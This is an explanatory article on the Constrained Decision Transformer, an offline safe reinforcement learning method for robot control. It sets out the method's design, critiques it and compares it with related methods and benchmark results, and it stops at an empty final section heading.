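# The Constrained Decision Transformer: safe reinforcement learning from recorded data with an adjustable cost limit

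## Learning safe behaviour from recorded data, up to early 2023

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a machine-learning method that trains a controller, such as the software steering a robot, from recordings of past behaviour. After training, the user can choose how much rule-breaking to allow. Ding Zhao's Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University developed CDT with co-authors at Google DeepMind. Liu, Guo and colleagues described it in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The method belongs to safe reinforcement learning, and most of its design addresses problems with earlier methods in that field.

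### Reward, cost and a limit on the average

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for picking an action given the current state. For a simulated car, the state is its position and speed, the action is how hard to accelerate and where to steer, and the reward at each step grows with speed. Training on that reward alone produces a policy that drives the car as fast as it can go.

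Suppose the car must also obey a speed limit. Safe reinforcement learning tracks violations with a number separate from the reward, called the cost. Here the simulator records a cost of 1 for each step over the limit. Subtracting a penalty from the reward instead would mean guessing its size, and the car would still speed if the penalty were too small or drive too slowly if it were too large. A trajectory is the record of one whole episode, listing the state, action, reward and cost at each step. If the car spends 12 steps over the limit, the trajectory has a total cost of 12.

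The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its total reward, C(τ) for its total cost and κ for the cost limit. The task is to find the policy that achieves

max E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The average on the cost side is easy to read past. With κ = 10, a car that never speeds in nine episodes and speeds for 100 steps in the tenth has an average cost of exactly 10, and it satisfies the constraint. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard one that forbids any violation at any step. CDT and most of its predecessors work with the soft kind, so "safe" in this literature usually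 means "within the limit on average". That is a good deal weaker than the everyday sense of the word.

### Why learn offline

A car that learns to obey a speed limit by trial and error has to break the limit during training, even if the finished policy respects it. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning only from data already collected, with no new interaction during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, saw uses for it in areas from healthcare and education to robotics. Xu and colleagues consider a policy that must learn from a batch of driving logs, some of which contain high-speed collisions.

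Offline learning uses only recorded data, so the learner can't try actions out. Most offline methods of the time relied on a critic, a learned function that predicts how much reward will follow from an action, and trained the policy to favour actions with high predictions. These predictions can be far too high for actions that are missing from the data. Online training would correct the error, because the learner would take such an action and collect less reward than predicted, but offline training can't. Offline algorithms therefore tend to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, or to assume the worst about whatever the data do not cover.

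*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) was an early paper on adding constraints to learning from recorded data. Its method handled only discrete actions, which rules out smooth steering and acceleration. Xu and colleagues object that it also assumes the recorded behaviour includes enough exploration.

### Putting a price on violations

The commonest way to enforce a cost limit is to turn it into a price. Training maximises

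E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − κ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. While the estimated cost exceeds κ, the algorithm raises λ, and speeding becomes less attractive. Once the estimate drops below κ, λ comes down again. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, two methods against which CDT's authors later compared their own, attach this rule to existing offline algorithms. BCQ proposes actions from a generative model of the recorded behaviour and adjusts them only slightly; BEAR penalises the statistical distance between the policy and the data.

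This simple recipe often trains badly. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, point out that the algorithm has to learn a critic, a policy and a multiplier that all depend on one another, which can be very unstable. Xu and colleagues note that the policy must keep its cost under the limit while staying close to the data, and that these demands may conflict if the data contain unsafe driving. Discarding the unsafe recordings removes the conflict but also loses their high-reward stretches. Ideally, a method would combine good parts of safe and unsafe trajectories into something better than either, which is called stitching.

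Their own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the explicit demand to stay close to the data and treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. It trains a second critic for cost and deliberately inflates its predictions for actions unlike the recorded ones, until they exceed the limit. The reward critic then learns from

r + γ E[1(Q_c ≤ κ) · Q_r]

Here Q_r and Q_c are the predicted future reward and cost of the next action, γ is the discount factor, and 1(Q_c ≤ κ) equals 1 when the predicted cost is within the limit κ and 0 otherwise. The predicted reward of an unsafe or unfamiliar next action is therefore not counted. The final policy maximises reward under the same filter.

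COptiDICE instead works with how often a policy visits each situation. For every recorded state and action, it estimates how often the best policy within the cost limit would produce that pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the data. It uses these ratios as weights, both to estimate the new policy's cost from recorded costs and to obtain the policy by imitating the data. Lee and colleagues found that limiting the plain cost estimate still led to violations, so COptiDICE limits an upper bound on the cost. In one test, they ran 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.10. When the data came from a policy with an average cost of 0.11, all the comparison methods broke the limit severely. COptiDICE generally met it, but gave up reward when data were scarce.

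### What a wrong cost estimate does

Liu and colleagues make two objections to this family of methods. One is that the cost estimates can be wrong. Suppose the cost limit κ is 10 and the current policy has a true average cost of 12, but the critic estimates 9. Because the estimate is below the limit, the algorithm lowers the penalty for violations. If the critic stays 3 units too low, training can settle where the estimate is 10 and the true cost is 13. If the critic is instead 3 units too high, the car ends up with a true cost of 7 and drives more slowly than it needs to.

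Errors in reward estimates matter less than errors in cost estimates, because maximising reward only requires ranking policies correctly. If the critic undervalues every policy by 3, the best one still ranks first. Errors that vary between actions can change the ranking, which is the overestimation problem that offline learning started with. Cost must stay within a fixed limit, so even a uniform error matters. Lee and colleagues had already made this argument in 2022, and their remedy was to use an upper bound on the cost estimate. This makes the method less likely to accept an unsafe policy but more likely to be overcautious.

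The other objection is that the user has to choose κ before training. In a multiplier method, changing the limit midway can destabilise λ and make training diverge. In CPQ, the limit is part of the formula used to train the reward critic. A new limit therefore requires a new policy. Stricter limits usually reduce reward, so an operator may well want to loosen the limit on an empty road and tighten it in traffic. Training a set of policies for different limits is a clumsy substitute. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* that closely spaced limits require training a great many policies, while widely spaced ones leave gaps.

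### The Decision Transformer

Research unrelated to safety offered a way round both objections. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) treated reinforcement learning as continuing a sequence, much as a language model continues a text.

For each step of a recorded trajectory, the return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. If the car earned 3, 2 and 5 over a three-step episode, its returns-to-go are 10, 7 and 5. The trajectory then becomes a sequence of tokens, the units a transformer processes, with the return-to-go, state and action in that order for each step. A GPT-style transformer takes in the most recent steps and predicts the action at each of them. A causal mask hides all later tokens, so the prediction for step 20 can use only the earlier steps and the return-to-go and state at step 20.

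The model learns by imitation, predicting the recorded action. For continuous controls such as steering, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Training uses no critic and doesn't build value estimates from other value estimates. Because the return-to-go labels examples of slow and fast driving with the reward that followed, the model learns which actions go with which outcome rather than just copying average behaviour.

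At deployment, the user supplies the first return-to-go as a request. If the user requests 10, the model picks an action of the kind that preceded a return of 10 in the data. If the car then earns a reward of 3, the next input is 7, and so on until the episode ends. The total reward the car collects tends to follow the request but is not guaranteed to match it.

Since the reward request is an input, the user can change it without retraining, and a cost limit could presumably be added the same way. Adding it is not straightforward, though, because the right reward request depends on the limit. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the car has to speed if the requested reward is too high and drives slower than it needs to if the request is too low.

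### Limits that the user can change

SaFormer, a January 2023 preprint from Tsinghua University, JD and Qianyuan Institute of Sciences, gives the transformer two extra tokens. One holds the cost limit, which stays constant through the episode, and the other holds the cost-to-go, which is the allowance still left. The model uses these tokens to predict which returns are plausible, samples a batch of them and proposes an action for each. A second transformer estimates the future cost of each proposed action and discards any that would exceed the remaining allowance. The model then carries out the action with the highest expected return among those left.

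Zhang and colleagues trained one SaFormer model on each of three datasets from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with total motor torque as the cost. They tested each model at four cost limits without retraining, and the models met 11 of the 12 limits. This result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because on one dataset the limits ran only from 4,490 to 4,526, and a Decision Transformer with no limit at all incurred a cost of about 4,532. Only one dataset offered a wide range of limits, and there SaFormer missed the strictest, with a cost of 4,203 against a limit of 3,928. Much of SaFormer's success depended on its check on proposed actions. Zhang and colleagues report that without this check, the model broke 55.6% of the limits they tried.

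TREBI, by Lin and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and the delivery company Meituan, appeared at the same ICML as CDT. It plans with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a whole future trajectory. During refinement, TREBI steers towards higher reward, and also towards lower cost whenever the plan exceeds the budget. The controller executes the first action, subtracts its cost from the budget, and replans at intervals with what remains. TREBI aims to keep every trajectory within budget, which is a stricter requirement than the CMDP's. In theory, it achieves this with probability one if the model is accurate.

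Lin and colleagues ran TREBI for ten days on a real advertising platform, where each advertiser sets a target for return on investment. In practice, 14.69% of TREBI's trajectories still missed the target, compared with 22.94% for BCQ-Lag, which was trained once on the average budget. *BCORLE(λ)*, an older method that could also change budgets without retraining, missed 18.66%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues built it for handing out shopping coupons and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. They copied the training data once for each of many values of λ and gave λ to the policy as an input. When the coupon budget changes, the operator looks up the λ whose estimated spending comes closest to the new budget without exceeding it.

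Liu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, CDT is "the first successful offline safe RL approach" capable of zero-shot adaptation, meaning that it follows a new cost limit at deployment without retraining. They restrict the claim to approaches that do this "without solving a constrained optimization", which excludes BCORLE(λ), a Lagrangian method. TREBI does not contradict the claim either, because the TREBI paper describes CDT as concurrent work on the same problem.

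SaFormer is harder to reconcile with CDT's claim to be first. Its offline training uses no multiplier and solves no constrained optimisation, and it adapted to new limits within the narrow ranges just described. Only the word "successful" in the claim could exclude it, and Liu and colleagues do not argue that SaFormer was unsuccessful. Their reference list omits SaFormer, TREBI and BCORLE(λ), although it includes work from as late as June 2023. They also write that all prior methods fail to generalise across limits, but they tested none of these three. CDT was one of several such methods developed at nearly the same time, and its claim to be first does not hold as written. Its main difference from SaFormer is that SaFormer uses a second network to check each action at deployment, while CDT has a single model and tries to build the priority of the cost limit into its training data.

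## How the Constrained Decision Transformer works

To build the priority of the cost limit into the training data, Liu and colleagues first need to know how much reward the recorded trajectories earned at each level of cost. Suppose the data hold just three recordings of the car:

| Trajectory | Total cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 4 | 50 |
| medium | 9 | 70 |
| fast | 20 | 90 |

The dataset Pareto frontier, PF(κ), is the highest total reward of any trajectory whose total cost is at most κ. With a limit of 10, the slow and medium trajectories qualify, so PF(10) = 70. The inverse Pareto frontier, IPF(κ), is the highest reward of any trajectory whose total cost is at least κ, so IPF(10) = 90. The reward frontier, RF(κ), is the highest reward at a cost of exactly κ. It is defined only at the recorded costs of 4, 9 and 20, so RF(10) is undefined.

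PF never falls as κ rises, because a looser limit only adds trajectories to choose from. PF(κ) is also a target for learning, because if each recorded trajectory has a policy that can reliably reproduce it, as Liu and colleagues assume, the best policy for a limit κ earns at least PF(κ).

### Does the data tempt the learner?

The difference between the two frontiers is

ε = PF(κ) − IPF(κ)

and Liu and colleagues call a dataset with this difference ε-reducible. In the toy data, ε = 70 − 90 = −20 at a limit of 10, so breaking the limit pays 20 extra. If the fast trajectory had earned only 60, ε would be +10. A learner that chased reward and ignored cost would then settle on the medium trajectory and stay within the limit anyway. In that case the safe problem reduces to ordinary offline reinforcement learning, hence the name.

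Liu and colleagues conjecture that the smaller ε is, the harder it is to find the best policy. They tested this on two simulated tasks, Ant-Run and Drone-Run, where a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. From each dataset they removed the trajectories that broke the cost limit and earned more than those exactly at the limit. This raised ε, measured as a fraction of the highest recorded return, from −0.040 to 0.189 on Ant-Run and from −0.281 to 0.102 on Drone-Run. They then trained three methods that ignore cost, the plain Decision Transformer, BCQ and BEAR, on both the full and the reduced data.

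The table gives averages over the two tasks. Normalised cost is the average total cost divided by the limit, and a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is 1 or below. Reward is scaled so that the lowest recorded return is 0 and the highest is 100.

| Method | Reward, full data | Cost, full data | Reward, reduced data | Cost, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 72.61 | 3.58 | 72.57 | 0.97 |
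| BCQ | 79.04 | 4.20 | 62.46 | 0.85 |
| BEAR | 66.59 | 1.08 | 58.74 | 0.28 |

Average costs fell sharply, but two methods still narrowly exceeded the cost limit on one task each with the reduced data. The Decision Transformer scored 1.03 on Drone-Run, and BCQ scored 1.19 on Ant-Run.

These numbers are weaker evidence for the conjecture than they seem, because deleting trajectories changes the training examples as well as ε. Once the unsafe high-reward trajectories are gone, a Decision Transformer asked for high reward has only safe ones to imitate, so its safer behavior follows almost directly from the definition of a positive ε. Two values of ε per task are also too few to show whether difficulty rises steadily as ε falls, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with methods designed to respect a cost limit.

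According to the CDT paper, values of ε are comparable only within one task, and a few lucky trajectories can distort them in noisy data or highly random environments. Still, ε is useful for describing how much reward the trajectories in a dataset gain by breaking the cost limit. At a limit of 10, it is negative in all five datasets of CDT's main tests, ranging from −0.281 on Drone-Run to −0.005 on Car-Run, where breaking the limit gains almost no reward.

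### The model and its loss

CDT adds one input, the cost-to-go, to the Decision Transformer. Each time step has four tokens: the return-to-go, the cost-to-go, the state and the action. The cost-to-go is the sum of the costs from that step to the end of the episode. For the medium trajectory, it starts at 9 and drops by 1 with each violation. Unsafe trajectories stay in the training data because their cost-to-go labels identify them as high-cost.

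The network is small, with three layers, eight attention heads and a context of 10 steps. Episodes in the tests last 100 to 300 steps, so the context covers at most a tenth of an episode. It doesn't need to include earlier steps to show how much of the allowance is left, because the cost-to-go gives that amount.

Where the Decision Transformer outputs a single action, CDT outputs a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each control. Training minimises

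−log π(a|o) − λH

averaged over the data. Here o stands for the input tokens, a for the recorded action, and π(a|o) for the probability density that the model gives that action. H is the entropy of the distribution, which grows with its spread, and λ is the weight on entropy. (This λ is unrelated to the price of cost in the Lagrangian methods.) The first term pulls the distribution towards the recorded action, while the second discourages the model from becoming too certain.

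For a single control, such as steering, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the loss works out as

(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + (1 − λ) log σ + constant

If the average squared error of the mean is E, the loss is lowest at σ² = E / (1 − λ). With λ = 0, the variance equals E. With λ = 0.1, it is about 11% larger. At λ = 1 or more, widening the distribution always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum. In this simple case λ therefore has to stay below 1, although the paper allows any non-negative value.

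In practice, the official CDT code probably tunes λ automatically during training. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), a paper on controlling physical systems such as fluids, used that code as a comparison method and lists a target entropy of −128 for a problem with 128 action dimensions. A target entropy normally means that training adjusts the entropy weight to keep the spread near a chosen level.

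### The case for random actions

At deployment, CDT samples its action from the Gaussian. Adding randomness to a controller that is meant to be safe looks odd, and Liu and colleagues defend it with a small example. In some state, three actions are available:

| Action | Reward | Cost | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | yes |
| a₂ | 2 | 0 | yes |
| a₃ | 3 | 10 | no |

In the data, reward rises from a₁ to a₂ with no cost, so a policy may wrongly extrapolate that a₃ is both safe and the best action. A deterministic policy then takes a₃ every time, at a cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards takes a₃ half the time, at an expected cost of 5.

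The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that the policy's most probable action is the dangerous one. Suppose instead that the policy correctly gives a₂ a probability of 0.8 and a₃ the remaining 0.2. Always taking the most probable action then has zero cost, while sampling has an average cost of 2. Sampling is safer only when the most probable action has a higher cost than the policy's average action, and the argument doesn't show that this is usually the case.

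CDT also doesn't weight actions by reward. Its Gaussian concentrates probability around the mean, so if the mean is far inside the unsafe range, most samples will be unsafe too. Randomness would help more if the recorded actions varied more in similar situations. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle with steering at −1 and half at +1, and any value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits it. A deterministic model trained on squared error predicts the average, 0, and hits the obstacle every time. A Gaussian fitted to the same data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its samples miss the obstacle about 62% of the time and hit it about 38% of the time.

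Liu and colleagues present their explanation as a conjecture, and they have other reasons for the design. A stochastic policy can explore if training later continues online, and the entropy term should reduce overfitting. In their tests, the Gaussian version did better than a deterministic one. They don't report a comparison between sampling from a trained Gaussian and always taking its mean, which would separate the effect of random actions from the effect of training the policy to output a distribution.

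### Requests the data cannot meet

A CDT user must request both a reward and a cost, and the two may conflict. For example, a user might request a reward of 85 at a cost of 10, when no toy trajectory within that limit earned more than 70. The medium trajectory nearly matches the requested cost and the fast one nearly matches the requested reward, but ordinary imitation doesn't train the model to favor either one, so it might fall short of the reward or exceed the cost limit.

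CDT's answer is relabelling, which adds examples of how to respond to impossible requests before training begins. The algorithm repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a cost limit κ at random between the lowest and highest recorded total costs.
2. Draw a reward request ρ at random between RF(κ) and a preset maximum.
3. Find the recorded trajectory with the highest reward among those that cost at most κ.
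4. Copy its states and actions unchanged, but shift every return-to-go and every cost-to-go by a constant so that the copy starts at (ρ, κ).
5. Add the copy to the training data.

For the request (85, 10), step 3 selects the medium trajectory, which has a reward of 70 and a cost of 9. The reward is 15 below the request and the cost is 1 below the limit, so every return-to-go goes up by 15 and every cost-to-go by 1. The middle row below shows a hypothetical point at which the car has earned 40 of its 70 reward and made 4 of its 9 violations.

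| Point in the medium trajectory | Original return-to-go, cost-to-go | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| start | 70, 9 | 85, 10 |
| partway | 30, 5 | 45, 6 |
| end | 0, 0 | 15, 1 |

The new labels no longer accurately describe what followed, because the copy ends with 15 units of reward still outstanding. But during training they give the model exactly the numbers it would receive at deployment if a user requested (85, 10) and the car then drove the medium trajectory. This is because the controller subtracts each reward and cost from the request as it goes.

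Step 3 gives the cost limit priority by excluding every trajectory over the limit before selecting the one with the highest reward. A rule that put reward first could have paired (85, 10) with the fast trajectory, shifting its return-to-go by −5 and its cost-to-go by −10. The model would then have learned to speed when given the same request.

The policy learns this priority from examples, and nothing enforces it when the policy runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CDT lacks rigorous safety guarantees. The examples also cover only limits within the recorded range. The toy data contain no trajectory with a cost below 4, so the policy has no safe trajectory to copy for a limit of 2.

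Relabelling also reduces a mismatch between the cost token's meaning in the original data and what the user means by it. In that data, a cost-to-go of 10 means that the trajectory went on to incur a cost of exactly 10, but the user means "at most 10". The relabelled copies add examples in which a trajectory labelled 10 incurs a cost of 9.

### A gap in the published algorithm

Step 2 is flawed as written because it needs RF(κ), which is defined only at recorded costs, while step 1 draws κ from a continuous range. In the toy data, RF has no value at 13.7 or at almost any other κ that step 1 could draw. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses the augmentation with the same restricted definition of RF.

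The authors' code library, OSRL, appears to fill the gap with a fitted curve. To run CDT, OSRL requires an additional package, OApackage, which can find the Pareto-optimal points of a dataset, according to its *Calculate a Pareto optimal set*. *From Uncertain to Safe* describes how CDT then fits a polynomial to the Pareto frontier and uses it to identify conflicting requests. The polynomial has a value at every κ, so the continuous draw causes no problem.

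The curve only approximates the frontier. A parabola through the three toy points is at about 73 when the cost is 10, so a request for 72 would count as feasible, although no trajectory within the limit earned more than 70. The fit also depends on the polynomial's degree, which *From Uncertain to Safe* lists as 4 for one version of its data and 0 for another. Degree 0 gives a flat line, which in the toy data would lie at 70 for every limit. At a limit of 5, the algorithm would then generate no copies for requests between 50 and 70, even though those requests would be impossible to meet.

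Drawing κ uniformly has a drawback. In the fluid-control experiment of *From Uncertain to Safe*, the training data covered a broad range of costs, while the desired cost lay in a narrow range. CDT failed to produce safe behaviour with higher returns, which the paper attributes to the augmentation treating all safe trajectories on the frontier alike.

### Lucky trajectories

Relabelling relies heavily on a few trajectories, so one bad trajectory can do a lot of harm. Suppose the toy data included a reckless drive that happened to have a cost of 8 and a reward of 95. It would be the best "safe" trajectory for every limit from 8 to 20, and about 75% of the copies would train the model to drive recklessly.

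CDT's code guards against this in two ways. First, it spreads the copies over several trajectories near the frontier point instead of always using the best one. The probability of choosing a neighbour is inversely proportional to the sum of its distance from the frontier point and a constant β, so closer neighbours get more copies. As described, the rule doesn't require the neighbour's own cost to be within the limit, which could weaken the priority that relabelling is meant to teach. Second, the code divides the plane of cost and reward into a grid and drops trajectories from cells that contain few of them, on the assumption that lucky results are rare.

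Liu and colleagues tested the guards on Drone-Run by changing the recorded costs of 0.1% to 2% of the high-cost trajectories so that they fell below the limit. On clean data, CDT had a reward of 63.64 and a normalised cost of 0.58.

| Guard | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling near the frontier | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 63.23 |
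| Density filter | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 63.55 |

Nine of the ten policies were safe, and the exception was the density filter at 2%. The filter also discarded some normal trajectories. Liu and colleagues give its averages as 0.76 and 63.39, which do not match their results for the five datasets. They report no run on the corrupted data without a guard, so the test shows that CDT with a guard tolerates a little corruption, but not how much the guards contribute.

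They suggest two further checks but don't test them. One is to learn how likely each recorded change of state is and discard the least likely trajectories. The other is to discard any trajectory that accounts for a suspiciously large share of the copies, such as 80 out of 100. But good trajectories can also have many copies. In the original toy data, the medium trajectory is the best choice for every limit from 9 to 20, which covers about 69% of the draws.

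### Running the policy

Deployment follows the Decision Transformer's loop, except that the user sets a cost limit as well as a reward request, say a request of 80 and a limit of 10. The controller then samples an action from the model's distribution. If the car earns a reward of 2 and incurs a cost of 1, the request becomes 78 and the limit becomes 9 for the next step.

The subtraction requires live feedback on both reward and cost, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. A simulator supplies this feedback at every step. A real car would need a sensor or a rule to detect each violation as it happens, and each missed violation would leave the cost-to-go, the remaining allowance, too high by 1.

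If the reward request is too low, the car may reach it early and spend the rest of the episode with a return-to-go at or below zero, which corresponds to behaviour that earned nothing further. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice as the highest return in the dataset, with the cost request set to the limit. For the toy data that means (90, 10), which no recorded trajectory can satisfy. The same is true of any dataset with a negative ε, because its highest return comes only at a cost above the limit. CDT is therefore normally given such requests, and how well it stays within the limit depends largely on the relabelled copies.

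The published algorithm has no rule for an exhausted budget. After ten violations under a limit of 10, the cost-to-go is 0. In the training data this value marks stretches with no further violations, so the model should now imitate careful driving. But if the car is going too fast to get back under the speed limit within one step, an eleventh violation is unavoidable and the cost-to-go becomes −1. No recorded trajectory has a negative cost-to-go, and the basic relabelling algorithm never creates one, because it only shifts costs upwards. The algorithm neither resets the value to zero nor stops the car, so the model has to extrapolate after the limit has been broken.

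## What the 2023 tests showed

CDT does not enforce the cost limit while the policy runs, so only tests can show how well the policy stays within it. Liu and colleagues tested CDT in simulation on five tasks. Three are running tasks: Ant-Run and Drone-Run, described earlier, and Car-Run, which has the same rules. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the robot earns reward for following a circle wider than the safe region, so a full lap breaks the constraint.

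The training data came from CPPO, an online safe-learning algorithm that adjusts a penalty on violations. Liu and colleagues trained CPPO in the simulator while gradually raising its cost limit, from 5 to 80 on most tasks, and stored all the trajectories it produced. They then removed some trajectories where many had similar cost and reward. This dataset suits CDT because, at each level of cost, it contains a capable learner's attempts to get as much reward as that level allowed, which ordinary driving logs might not.

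Each method had 100,000 training steps and a cost limit of 10. Each score is an average over 20 episodes for each of three random seeds. Liu and colleagues ranked any safe policy above any unsafe one, then compared safe policies by reward and unsafe ones by cost.

### CDT against the older methods

One of the comparison methods, BC-Safe, imitates only the recorded trajectories that stay within the cost limit. Another is a Decision Transformer with a cost-to-go token but none of CDT's other changes.

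| Method | Mean reward | Mean normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| BC-Safe | 71.04 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with cost token | 86.37 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 79.47 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.92 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 59.44 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.72 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |

Only CDT and BC-Safe were safe on all five tasks, and CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe on each. CDT had the highest reward of any safe method on every task except Car-Run, where BEAR-Lag scored 99.09 to CDT's 99.00 and had a lower cost. CPQ's normalised cost was at most 0.14 on three tasks, but 4.28 on Drone-Run and 9.67 on Drone-Circle. The Drone-Circle figure is about 97 units of cost per episode, against a limit of 10. Liu and colleagues attribute this variation to inaccurate cost estimates, which fits the pattern, but they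 do not report how inaccurate the estimates were.

CDT's average lead over BC-Safe is 12 points, and about half of it comes from Drone-Run, where CDT scored 63.64 and BC-Safe 32.73. On the other four tasks the lead averages 7 points. BC-Safe was also an unusually weak baseline on Drone-Run, where imitating all the recorded trajectories, both safe and unsafe, gave a reward of 49.58 at a cost of only 0.28.

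That figure comes from a set of further imitation baselines, which Liu and colleagues included to check that CDT did more than copy its data. One imitated all the trajectories, one only those with high costs, one those near the Pareto frontier, and one those near the cost limit. None was safe on all five tasks. CDT is ahead of the best safe imitator for each task, chosen with hindsight, on every task and by 7 points on average.

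The tests left out an obvious baseline, a policy trained only on trajectories that are within the limit and near the frontier. CDT's relabelled copies come from exactly those trajectories. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of CDT's lead comes from the transformer and how much from choosing good examples.

### What each component contributed

Liu and colleagues also removed CDT's components one at a time. The comparison includes the Decision Transformer with a cost token, which lacks both relabelling and random actions. The last column below leaves out Car-Run because two very large costs on that task dominate the averages.

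| Version | Mean reward | Mean cost | Mean cost without Car-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CDT | 82.99 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| No entropy term | 82.48 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| No relabelling | 84.97 | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| Deterministic actions | 86.02 | 4.55 | 1.30 |
| Decision Transformer with cost token | 86.37 | 4.42 | 2.57 |

The paper's clearest result is the effect of relabelling, which roughly halved the cost and lowered reward by only 2 points. Without relabelling, CDT exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks.

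The deterministic version looks far worse on average, mostly because of its normalised cost of 17.53 on Car-Run, or about 175 units of cost in a 200-step episode. Its reward there was 101.52, higher than any recorded trajectory's, so the car behaved in a way the data did not contain. The Decision Transformer with a cost token did much the same. This fits the argument that deterministic policies are more likely to extrapolate into unsafe actions, but the extreme failure occurred on only one task. On the other four, removing relabelling did slightly more damage than removing randomness, and removing both was much worse than removing either alone.

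Removing the entropy term made little difference. The cost on Car-Circle rose to 1.07, just over the limit, but costs on two other tasks fell. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and differences this small could easily be noise.

### Changing the requests

To test zero-shot adaptation, Liu and colleagues kept the requested reward fixed and varied the cost limit. The fixed-limit methods need retraining for each new limit, so the team compared CDT with multi-task imitation, which adds the total cost of each recorded trajectory to the state and learns to copy the recorded action. At deployment, the user replaces that total with the desired limit.

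CDT's actual cost rose with the requested limit and stayed below it. Once the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data, CDT's cost levelled off. Multi-task imitation adapted reasonably well within the recorded range, but beyond that range its cost climbed steeply on Car-Run and its reward fell on other tasks.

Liu and colleagues describe the result beyond the recorded range as safe extrapolation, but extrapolating to looser limits is easy, because a policy that keeps behaving as it did at the loosest recorded limit will satisfy any looser one. Limits stricter than anything in the data would be a harder test. The comparison with multi-task imitation is also lenient, because that method has no reward request and therefore copies high-reward and low-reward trajectories of the same cost alike.

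The companion experiment held the cost limit fixed and raised the requested reward. With relabelling, the actual reward rose and then levelled off while the cost stayed within the limit. Without relabelling, the cost rose until it exceeded the limit. This difference matters in practice because users will normally request more reward than the limit allows. Together with the earlier test on corrupted recordings, the result supports the claim that CDT tolerates some bad inputs.

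### How close did CDT come to the Pareto frontier?

Liu and colleagues write that sequence models have great potential for "near Pareto optimal task performance", but the paper's reward scores do not measure this directly. A score of 100 corresponds to the highest reward in the whole dataset, including trajectories far over the cost limit. For a limit of 10, the relevant target is PF(10), the highest reward among recorded trajectories that stay within that limit.

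The published values of ε make it possible to estimate that target. Because ε is negative on all five tasks at a limit of 10, the highest recorded reward comes from a trajectory over the limit, which gives

IPF(10) = r_max

where r_max is the highest recorded reward. Liu and colleagues divide ε by r_max, so their normalised value is

ε̂ = (PF(10) − r_max) / r_max

and therefore

PF(10) / r_max = 1 + ε̂

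For Drone-Run, ε̂ is −0.281, so the best trajectory within the limit earned 71.9% of the highest recorded reward. If the lowest recorded reward is close to zero, that trajectory also scores about 72 on the 0–100 scale.

| Task | Estimated frontier score | CDT | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 96.0 | 89.8 | 6.2 |
| Car-Circle | 94.4 | 89.5 | 4.9 |
| Car-Run | 99.5 | 99.0 | 0.5 |
| Drone-Circle | 79.2 | 73.0 | 6.2 |
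| Drone-Run | 71.9 | 63.6 | 8.3 |

By this estimate, CDT reached about 94% of the frontier on average. Its mean shortfall was 5 points, compared with 17 for BC-Safe. CDT's score of 63.6 on Drone-Run therefore looks low mostly because of the scale.

The assumption about the lowest reward matters most on the drone tasks. If the lowest reward on Drone-Run were 20% of the highest, the frontier would score 64.9 and CDT would almost reach it. If it were −20% of the highest, the frontier would score 76.6 and CDT's shortfall would grow to 13 points. The comparison also puts CDT at a slight disadvantage, because it compares CDT's average over 60 episodes with the single best recorded trajectory.

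However, a policy could beat the dataset's frontier and still meet the cost limit, even by only replaying recorded trajectories, because the limit applies to the average cost. In the toy data from the previous section, a policy could drive the medium trajectory in ten episodes out of eleven and the fast one in the eleventh. Its average cost would be exactly 10 and its average reward 71.8, compared with a PF(10) of 70. Stitching might do better still. CDT scored below the estimated frontier on all five tasks, so these results show no sign that it combined trajectories into something better than the best safe one it had seen.

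### A wider test on 38 tasks

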